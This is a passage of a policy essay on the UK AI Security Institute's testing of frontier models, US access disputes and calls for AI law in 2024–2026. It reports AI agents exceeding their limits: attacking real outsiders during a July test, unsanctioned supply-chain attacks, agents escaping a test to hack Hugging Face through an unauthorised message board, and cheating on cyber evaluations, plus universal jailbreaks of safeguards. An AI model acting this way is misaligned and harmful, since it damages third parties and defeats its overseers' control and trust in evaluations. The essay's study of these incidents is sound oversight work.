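The German blog ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) summarised the figures behind that judgement. OpenAI reported that for each day a researcher worked, AI agents did nearly six eight-hour days of work under that researcher's direction, up from half a day at the start of the year. Without human help, the agents completed almost half of the research tasks that lasted several hours. Anthropic reported that AI models led 26% of its research and development, with people only supervising, up from less than 1% in February. METR, an independent organisation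 that evaluates AI models, estimated from internal company data that this use of AI was making models improve about twice as fast as before.

These figures measure different things, and the first two came from companies describing their own work. Six days of an agent's work may also be worth much less than six days of a good researcher's. METR's estimate is more informative because it concerns how quickly the models improved rather than how much work they did.

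AISI had its own evidence of acceleration from cyber security. It had earlier found that the length of the tasks models could complete by themselves was doubling every eight months. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models released since were improving even faster.

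AISI's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, explained why this matters for alignment. More capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI, and the cycle may run faster than people can measure what each new model can do or develop protections against it. As AI systems do more of the work, each generation also has more influence over the next. AISI did not present this as inevitable, noting that people still set the research priorities and judged the results, and that there were reasons progress might slow.

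The same tools could speed up alignment research, but researchers would then be relying on AI systems to help make AI systems reliable, and they would need some way to tell whether the systems' work was sound. This is the problem of scalable oversight, which AISI's alignment team described in 2025 as unsolved.

The directors told Burnham that current safety techniques had serious limits, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The alignment team had written much the same about AGI eighteen months earlier, in a post for fellow researchers.

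In May 2026, AISI drew on 25 expert interviews for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report on how people oversee AI systems now and how that oversight could weaken as the systems become more capable.

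## Model testing after the renaming, and the subjects that were dropped

AISI's tests of dangerous abilities became much harder after February 2025, and it continued its research on persuasion and emotional reliance on chatbots. Bias is the clearest example of a subject that disappeared, although AISI had published very little on it even before Kyle excluded it.

### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

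In autumn 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. The tests covered four subjects: biology, cyber-attacks, software and AI development, and safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each institute ran its own tests, and both gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release.

The UK institute used 47 "capture the flag" challenges for the cyber tests, in which the model has to break into a computer system and find a hidden string of text, the flag. Scoring is automatic, because the model either produces the flag or does not. Fifteen challenges came from a public competition. Experts wrote the other 32 privately, which reduced the risk that the model had seen the answers in training.

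The model worked as an agent. It was given the task and a set of software tools, chose an action, received the result and chose again until it succeeded or ran out of time. It had ten attempts at each challenge and passed if at least one succeeded. This standard is generous but suits hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has failed and try again.

The upgraded model solved 90% of the 29 challenges rated for people with technical skills but no security training, up from 82% for the previous version. It solved 36% of the 14 challenges rated for "apprentices", people with one to three years in cyber security, up from 29%, a difference of only one challenge. No model solved any of the three harder challenges.

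Staff also worked alongside the model, giving it hints or correcting its course, to find out how much human help it needed. On one expert-level task, it consistently found two of the three weaknesses but could not complete the central part, even with hints.

The American institute separately tested the model on 40 public hacking challenges. The model solved 32.5% of them, slightly fewer than the best of the older models. The institute also gave it multiple-choice questions on practical biology. Without tools, the model did significantly worse than human experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. With tools, it beat the experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences.

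The two institutes left much out of their tests and published results. The UK did not publish its biology results. Its cyber tests did not cover tricking people into giving up access, writing malicious code or knowledge of critical infrastructure, and none of the challenges required the skills of a state's hackers. The testers had limited time, tried only one agent design and spent far less than a human expert would have cost. They warned against taking the results as a sign that the model was safe to release. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, by the US advocacy group Center for AI Policy, nevertheless found "significant shortcomings" in the safeguards the testers examined.

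Three months before Kyle announced that AISI would not focus on bias, the most detailed test the institute had published already did not cover bias, persuasion or any other social effect.

### Zero Energy, the 2026 cyber test

By 2026 AISI was testing whether models could attack a whole network. It used a cyber range, a set of simulated computers in which the model had to complete a long sequence of steps without help. A model that is good at single puzzles may still fail on a range, because a range requires it to plan, remember what it has found and recover from mistakes.

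In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of AISI's attack simulations, completing a 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

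AISI later built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, 2026) describes the hardest, Zero Energy, as a company network whose security design experts had reviewed. It has stronger controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in, so a model has to discover a weakness they did not intend.

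OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing.

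AISI published the results on 1 December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes them as evidence of a rapid advance since April. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience.

Three features of the test made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which a customer using the public version would first have to get round. No security team was watching the network. According to Thesis9, a set-up error also gave the model a head start. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the error cannot explain why it failed and the newer models succeeded.

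Even with those allowances, the change since 2024 is very large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed most of the apprentice-level puzzles, even though it needed only one success in ten to pass. GPT-6.2 Astra took over an entire network every time. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer". AISI will need a harder range, because one that the best model always completes can no longer distinguish that model from a better one.

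The Zero Energy report covers only cyber-attacks and only OpenAI's models, although AISI expects to test other companies' models later. The two institutes released a second joint pre-release test, of OpenAI's o1, in December 2024. In the posts AISI has listed since then, tests of named models mostly cover either cyber abilities or misbehaviour, and none covers all four subjects of the Sonnet report.

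AISI may still be testing the other subjects. It had withheld its biology results in 2024 too, and it can share findings privately with companies and ministers. Its coverage also depends on what companies let it see. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. But outsiders now get a detailed public account of a new model's hacking abilities and much less about its biology abilities.

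### Biology, chemistry and safeguards

Most of what AISI has published on biology and chemistry is in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which came out in December 2025 and combined results from more than 30 models. Until then, the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with the companies, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The simplest of these tests measures knowledge. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry, on topics such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. For comparison, people with PhDs answered them too, scoring 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models did worse than the biologists in 2022, overtook them at the start of 2024 and scored about 60% higher than them by 2025.

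AISI also tests whether models can apply what they know by asking them to write full laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. An AI grader marks each protocol out of ten, and a mark below five means at least one essential part is missing. Staff had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check that the marks were valid. Models first wrote workable protocols in late 2024.

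AISI then tested whether this helps people. The odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virus experiment were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used a frontier model as for people who had only the internet. This result is closer to the real danger than a quiz score, but someone with a feasible protocol still has to carry out the experiment. AISI also reported that novices had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but it did not publish the figures.

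To test safeguards, experts pose as attackers and look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of harmful request. They have found one for every system they have tested, so how long it takes is more informative than whether they succeed. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

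The improvement was uneven. Companies had put most effort into preventing biological misuse, and safeguards against other harmful requests were often much easier to bypass. Basic, widely known methods still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not noticeably better protected, so AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts into them. This supports outside testing, and arguably a legal duty to undergo it, since a company that neglects its safeguards can also decline to be tested. AISI did not name the companies, so customers cannot use the report to choose a better-protected model.

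Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are the hardest to protect. Users can easily remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot fix weaknesses in copies it no longer controls. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks. Even perfect safeguards at the leading companies would therefore delay cyber misuse by only months.

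### Changes in the measurements

The last row of the table comes from the July 2026 study of open-weight models, and the others from the Trends Report.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks solved | Under 9%, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
| Length of cyber task a model can complete alone, in human working time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |
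| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Simplified self-replication tasks completed | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Expert time to defeat biological safeguards | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |
| Gap between open-weight and leading closed models on cyber | 6 to 10 months, most of 2025 | 4 to 7 months, July 2026 |

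The figures from 2025 are already out of date, because the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks has shortened since then.

The self-replication figures need more care than the others because AISI tested separate, simplified skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as obtaining computing power. Models did well at the early stages but struggled with the later ones, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. AISI had seen no model spontaneously try to copy itself.

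AISI has also found reasons to distrust its own scores. In summer 2026 it reported that capping the computing power an agent may use changes the agent's measured ability and even how fast the frontier appears to move. A low cap can make a model look weaker than it is. The institute also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which can make a model look more skilled than it is. It now has staff and software tools for reading the full record of what an agent did, so it does not have to rely on the final score.

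### Agents that act without instructions

Most tests of dangerous abilities measure what a model can do when instructed. AISI also studies actions that agents take without being asked, and in July 2026 it encountered this problem in its own systems.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI had run a single hacking challenge 122 times with several models. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had disabled some of their safety filters. The institute disclosed in its *Incident Report* that in 10 of those runs, an agent had taken action against real people and organisations outside the test. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

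AISI's follow-up work combined security with alignment. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned software supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October it published a study of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack during the July incident. AISI also described improvements to its own security and the work that remained.

All ten of the 122 runs came from one challenge under deliberately permissive conditions, so the figure does not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. The incident shows why misuse is hard to separate from loss of control. AISI was testing whether criminals could use these models for hacking, and some of the agents attacked outsiders without anyone telling them to. A tester that studied only hostile users would have had no reason to investigate the agents' own behaviour.

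The incident also embarrassed an institute that advises others on AI security. AISI published a full technical report a week later, although the voluntary system does not require anyone to be that open.

### What the institute studied before and after

Ministers set the original list of subjects in 2023. The later entries in the table come from the Trends Report and the list of posts on AISI's website, which runs to October 2026.

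| Subject | Before February 2025 | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | Founding priority; question sets | Question sets, protocols, laboratory troubleshooting, specialised biological models |
| Cyber-attacks | Founding priority; short challenges | Short challenges and whole simulated networks |
| Safeguards | Founding priority; tests of several models | Timed attacks by experts; automated attacks |
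| Loss of control | Founding priority; early tests of agents | Self-replication, sandbagging, sabotage, unrequested attacks |
| Crime | Societal impacts team took it on in 2024 | A team of its own; fraud and child abuse imagery |
| Manipulation and democracy | In the founding remit | Studies of persuasion and of voters |
| Psychological harm | In the founding remit | Surveys and trials on emotional reliance |
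| Privacy | In the founding remit | Part of one international exercise, on leaks of sensitive information |
| Bias and discrimination | In the founding remit; the careers experiment | Ministers excluded it; no posts about it |

On this evidence, Kyle's promise that the work "won't change" was roughly right about weapons, hacking and safeguards, but it understated how much the work on agents would grow. Ministers did not mention manipulation, psychological harm or privacy in February 2025, which left it unclear whether work on them would continue. The table shows that work on the first two did continue. Privacy almost vanished as a separate subject, though it had never been prominent in AISI's publications.

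### Persuasion and emotional reliance

AISI now publishes much of its social research under the heading "Human Influence". One study surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters about their use of AI before the July 2024 general election. About 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used chatbots to research election topics in the week before the vote.

AISI then ran randomised trials comparing chatbots with ordinary internet searches. Both increased people's belief in accurate information, and reduced their belief in misinformation, by almost the same amount. AISI noted that other studies had found different results.

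A larger set of experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025, was less reassuring. Participants discussed political issues with a model, and the researchers measured how much their views changed. Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model to persuade had a greater effect than making it larger. With that training, a small open model could rival a much bigger one. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

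The two studies are compatible. Most people who ask a chatbot about an election are looking for information, and an ordinary chatbot seems to inform them about as well as a search engine. The danger comes from someone who deliberately builds a persuasive model, and the second study suggests they would not need a frontier company's resources.

To study emotional reliance, AISI surveyed 2,028 people in the UK and found that 33% had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Researchers also studied an online forum for users of AI companions. During one service outage, people posted at more than 30 times the usual rate, and many described anxiety, restlessness or disrupted sleep. These posts suggest how strong emotional reliance can become, but forum members are probably more attached to their chatbots than most users, so the survey is a better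 guide to how common such use is.

Some of this research must have begun under the old name, since the voter survey concerned an election seven months before the renaming. But AISI also started new work. In April 2026 it published a study of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and in June a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when people ask. It also awarded 20 grants for research on AI's wider effects on society in April 2025, completing a programme it had opened in October 2024.

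This work did become more selective. AISI explained in the Trends Report that it studied social effects "closely coupled with capability progress", as opposed to "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". That includes persuasion, because models become better at it as they improve, but excludes the environmental costs that Birtwistle wanted the government to study. AISI gave a little attention to jobs, another of his concerns, in February 2026, when it ran a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI increases workers' productivity.

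### The criminal misuse team

Ministers presented the criminal misuse team as the main addition of February 2025. The UK government linked the team's work on child sexual abuse images to a plan to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised to produce such images.

AISI has published only a few posts on the team's subjects. In mid-2025 it described how it planned to track and reduce the criminal use of AI. In December it set out how it was working with government and outside experts to stop people making and spreading AI-generated images of child abuse. In early 2026 it published a method for measuring how much text-based models help with three complex kinds of fraud and cybercrime. AISI also took part in an international exercise in July 2025 that tested how agents handle fraud.

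The fraud method is the most substantial of these because other testers can use it to compare models and track changes over time. The earlier posts mostly explain an approach. AISI cannot publish everything it learns about how AI could help criminals, and the team may have done unpublished work for the Home Office. But AISI has published far more work on hacking than on any other kind of crime.

### Who tests for bias now

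No post on AISI's list has a title or summary about bias or discrimination, before or after February 2025. The careers experiment was one of several early demonstrations, and AISI does not seem to have followed it up. Kyle's announcement therefore ended very little published research. Its main effect was to let staff and potential collaborators know that AISI would not return to the subject.

Critics such as Birtwistle see that as a loss even if AISI had done little so far. The institute has the staff, the computing power and, when companies agree, access to models before release. If a frontier model treats people differently according to their background, thousands of products built on it may do the same. Testing the model once, before release, would be cheaper than finding the fault in each product.

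Ministers replied in 2025 that other teams and existing law covered the problem. Data protection law requires organisations to use personal data fairly, and equality law forbids employers and service providers to discriminate. If a company uses AI to sift job applications, the data protection regulator can investigate how the company handles applicants' information, and a rejected applicant can bring a discrimination claim.

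There is a good argument for dealing with bias this way. Whether a difference in treatment is unfair often depends on the decision and the people it affects, and a regulator looking at a real recruitment tool knows both. A general test on invented teenagers might show little about how that tool treats real applicants.

But these powers mostly apply once a product is in use, and they most affect the organisation using it, like the accountancy firm in the Conservatives' example. Neither data protection law nor equality law requires a developer to submit an unreleased model for a bias test.

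The critics are therefore right that there is a gap, but it is narrower than some of them described. Public bodies can still act against discrimination by a hospital, bank or employer that uses AI. But none of the bodies that ministers named has taken over comparing frontier models for bias before public release, which AISI was equipped to do and had barely started.

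## When companies withheld models from the institute, September and October 2026

AISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first, and the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until US agencies had tested them. The US government dropped the request in October, after the UK's AI minister lobbied against it.

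### US controls before September

Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April but did not release it to the public because of its hacking abilities. According to The Star, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI. His department worried that users could bypass the models' safeguards. In a House of Lords debate four days later, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026), a minister said AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations to have both models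 before their release. A peer replied that Anthropic had been given less than 90 minutes to comply, and that the White House had gone from no AI regulation "to 100% control".

The restrictions came too late to stop AISI's pre-release tests, but their wording covered any foreign national, which would include most of the institute's staff. Lutnick lifted them on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile".

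The US government continued to influence who could use new models after it lifted the order. In July CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the administration was deciding which companies and organisations could have the latest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government approved releases. Both accounts could be true, since an administration that had just cut off a company's foreign customers could get much of what it wanted through informal requests.

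### Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The company offered it only to approved partners because it has relaxed safeguards (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). About a week later, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model before the launch, although comparable American organisations had.

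The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeated the FT's claim that no company had withheld a major model from the institute before. That can be true only since early access became normal, after the institute's first months.

Anthropic did not explain why it had left AISI out. In its launch announcement, quoted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), the company wrote that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible. The passage suggests that US officials had a say in who received the model, but it does not show whether they told Anthropic to exclude AISI or the company decided to be cautious after June.

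UK officials told the Financial Times they feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies, which they saw as aligning themselves with the Trump administration. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described a fear that only Washington would review frontier models in future. The administration had not published its framework for AI security, so outsiders would have struggled to judge how thorough such reviews were.

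Anthropic does not seem to have singled out the UK. The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but did not get Mythos 5.1 either. This counts against the American lawyer Preston Byrne's suggestion that Britain might get earlier access to American software if it regulated online speech less.

OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it on 3 September, even though OpenAI rated the model's cyber abilities as "critical". When journalists asked about Anthropic, the Cabinet Office cited this test and said the institute was still working closely with both companies. If the White House already had a firm rule against early British testing, OpenAI must have met its terms or been exempted. If there was no such rule, Anthropic was following either a restriction specific to Mythos or its own judgement.

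### The White House request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. It cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

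The White House almost certainly made the request, since officials on both sides confirmed it, but the date is less clear. Politico's report came more than three weeks after the release of Mythos 5.1, so the request may have caused Anthropic's decision or followed it.

The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared their models with partners. Wanting time to repair government networks before a powerful hacking model spreads is a better reason to delay customers than to delay a small group of government testers. American officials could have cited AISI's accident in July, when agents under test attacked outside organisations, but the reason the senior official gave Politico was "Because they're American companies".

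The same official said this had been US policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Britain tested Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release, which is hard to reconcile with that claim unless American agencies had finished with each model first.

Less has been reported about what the companies did next. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request so far, citing Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to three models launched on 22 September and counted Claude Opus 5.5 as the second model that Anthropic had refused to submit that month, but neither company had confirmed this to him. Anthropic is firmly known to have withheld only Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI is not firmly known to have withheld any model.

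| Model | Released in 2026 | Did AISI have it before release? | Known US government involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Anthropic) | By 12 June | Yes | Barred foreign nationals from 12 to 30 June |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September | No | Worked with Anthropic on who else could have it |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September | Yes | None reported |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 22 September | Reportedly not; unconfirmed | Reportedly asked both companies to wait |

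### What AISI could still do

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model. He already faced a separate complaint from Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee on business. Byrne had been trying since July to arrange a meeting with AISI. On 7 September Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, told de Zoete that the institute had only just replied and had offered a date when MPs would be away.

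The institute appeared before the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October, alongside senior government officials. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had spoken first, followed by representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. MPs asked the companies how they worked with the institute, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

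When a company withholds a model from AISI and then sells it to the public, AISI can still test it as any customer could. But AISI would find problems later, after criminals could also look for them, and the model's safeguards would be on, which limits what testers can learn.

AISI could not do even this with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had released it only to selected American organisations. AISI could continue to study older models, and in October it published its research on Mythos 5's behaviour during the July accident. It could also ask Anthropic again for the newer model, but it could not order the company to hand it over, delay the launch or fine the company.

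*Guardrails for growth* (2026), the November report by Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, said that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the government's. The autumn's events concerned access before release, but receiving Mythos 5.1 on time would not have given AISI any more power to make companies disclose incidents or act when the assessments differed.

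### Access restored

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which carried Reuters' account, said American developers could now give AISI early access without getting into trouble with their own government. Reuters saw a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety. On 9 October, Donald Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

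Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, confirmed on 12 October that AISI would keep its pre-release access. The Telegraph said he had lobbied for the change. Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Narayan himself credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles.

Narayan said he was "very confident" that the UK would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The UK relied on frontier AI for security as well as research. In the same speech, he set up a task force to protect government systems from AI-driven attacks, and said two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weaknesses.

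The change let the companies cooperate again but did not require them to. Neither Reuters nor Stan reported that AISI had since received Mythos 5.1. Narayan had not publicly threatened a law. On 23 September, the day before Politico's story, Narayan (2026) had written to Byrne that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

By December the government was describing the system as if it worked normally. David Reed, a Conservative MP, asked whether the foreign secretary had discussed Anthropic's decision to pause its next frontier model with the Americans. Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, replied on 3 December that AISI worked closely with Anthropic and other developers and was still testing "the world's most capable models" before their release (Reed and Elmore, *USA*, 2026). He did not say that AISI tested all of them, and he did not mention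 the events of September.

His answer has some support. Two days earlier, AISI had published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra that it ran with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer could not have arranged. The tests are good evidence that OpenAI cooperated, but they don't show whether Anthropic did.

### What a testing duty could have changed

Kyle had told peers in 2024 that the frontier AI bill would make pre-release testing compulsory. The simplest such requirement would bar a company from selling a frontier model in the UK until AISI had tested it. The effect of that requirement would depend on why the company was withholding the model.

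A company might be unwilling to share a model because it fears leaks, a delayed launch or an embarrassing result. Anthropic gave a commercial reason for withholding information in another dispute with Byrne's committee, over METR's report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. On 4 December White (2026), who runs Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* to give MPs the unredacted version, saying the missing information could help competitors. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work harder to verify. Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December.

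The dispute was about a document, not a model, but the reluctance is similar, and no government had asked Anthropic to keep the information secret. A sales rule could overcome it fairly well, because a few weeks of confidential testing would probably cost a company less than losing its British customers. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said after the Mythos release that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth", and he was right about companies that are free to cooperate and choose not to.

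A company is in a different position when its own government has asked it to wait. The White House wanted American agencies to receive the models first, but did not ask companies to exclude AISI for good. A company could therefore have obeyed both governments by submitting its model to the Americans, then to AISI, and only then selling it in the UK. British customers would have got the model later as a result.

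A rule requiring AISI to test models before they were sold in the UK might have made a real difference for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If the reports about them are correct, the companies would have had to get the test done before launch or make British customers wait. They would also have had a commercial reason to press the White House for a quick review. Only British ministers are reported to have lobbied for AISI's access.

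A British statute could do much less about a US order like the one in June. If US law forbade Anthropic to give a model to foreign nationals, no British statute could make it lawful for the company to give that model to AISI. The sales rule would have no effect, because the order would already have stopped sales to British customers.

The rule is the most obvious choice for a law, but it would not have covered the best-known example of a company bypassing AISI either. Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 in the UK on 1 September, so the rule would have applied only when the company extended access to British organisations.

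That is a serious gap, because a model can do harm in countries where nobody sells it, for example if thieves steal it or an agent attacks computers abroad. Parliament could go further and make a company submit all its frontier models as a condition of selling any of them in the UK. Anthropic would then have had to choose between showing AISI Mythos 5.1 and giving up its existing British business. But if the US government had forbidden Anthropic to share the model, the UK would have been punishing an American company for obeying American law. Byrne's committee noted that most of the leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction.

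Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought the problem would get worse. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and might see foreign testing as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than another two years "unserious". The October reversal is evidence against such a firm prediction, although Narayan's caution suggests he saw the same danger.

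The wording of any law would also have mattered. Kyle had referred only to "the relevant safety institute", without specifying the British one. Anthropic had given Mythos 5.1 to comparable American organisations, which might have been enough to comply with a law that used Kyle's phrase.

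## The renewed argument over a law, September to December 2026

The US government changed its mind in October 2026 and AISI regained early access to new models, but by then the argument in Britain was about more than access. AI agents had attacked outside organisations, researchers at AI companies had resigned over safety, and many MPs wanted legal powers over the developers. Ministers offered better cyber defences and a campaign for an international agreement. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the compulsory testing that Peter Kyle had promised two years earlier.

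### Escaped agents and resignations

In a letter to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September, Chi Onwurah wrote that several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data sets (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. Onwurah asked what companies had to report after such an incident and whether their voluntary commitments were still enough.

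Onwurah also objected to Matt Clifford's new job. Anthropic had hired Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan and had advised the prime minister, just as MPs were asking whether to regulate the company. He was taking a global lobbying role but intended to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which spends public money on AI research. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest".

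*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a growing number of reports that agents built by American companies had carried out cyber-attacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who believed that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", resigned over what he saw as the companies' failure to "act responsibly". On 13 October, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Liam Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that they too had left over safety concerns.

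Coxon's prediction is one person's judgement, and an attack on a website does little to support it. But the attacks made it hard to deny that companies sometimes lost control of agents they were testing.

Kyle's bill, Labour's original proposal, would not have dealt with the Hugging Face attack. The bill was about testing models before release, and the attack happened during a test. Rules on how securely companies run their tests and how quickly they report accidents would have been more relevant.

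Other parliamentarians wanted a much broader law. On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for legislation covering the whole AI supply chain and a single regulator with the "teeth to ensure enforcement". The committee wanted people to know when AI played a part in decisions about them, and to get redress if it went wrong.

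Breese thought legislators were caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with existing harm. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chaired the human rights committee, was trying to do both. Six days before the committee's report came out, he had introduced a bill on the most extreme risk.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), Sobel had blamed "competing priorities" for the government's failure to introduce its promised AI bill. He argued that the bill should outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence and create a system to enforce the ban. Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of AI that would surpass people's abilities and might escape their control.

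He introduced his own bill on 8 September 2026, under a procedure that lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It would ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating a superintelligent system. The first stated purpose of the draft text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, is to prevent such development within the United Kingdom. The draft would also establish "monitoring and control powers".

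Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support the bill, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The Labour left-winger John McDonnell and the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith both signed. The signatories also wanted Burnham to seek an international agreement in 2027, when the UK would hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China.

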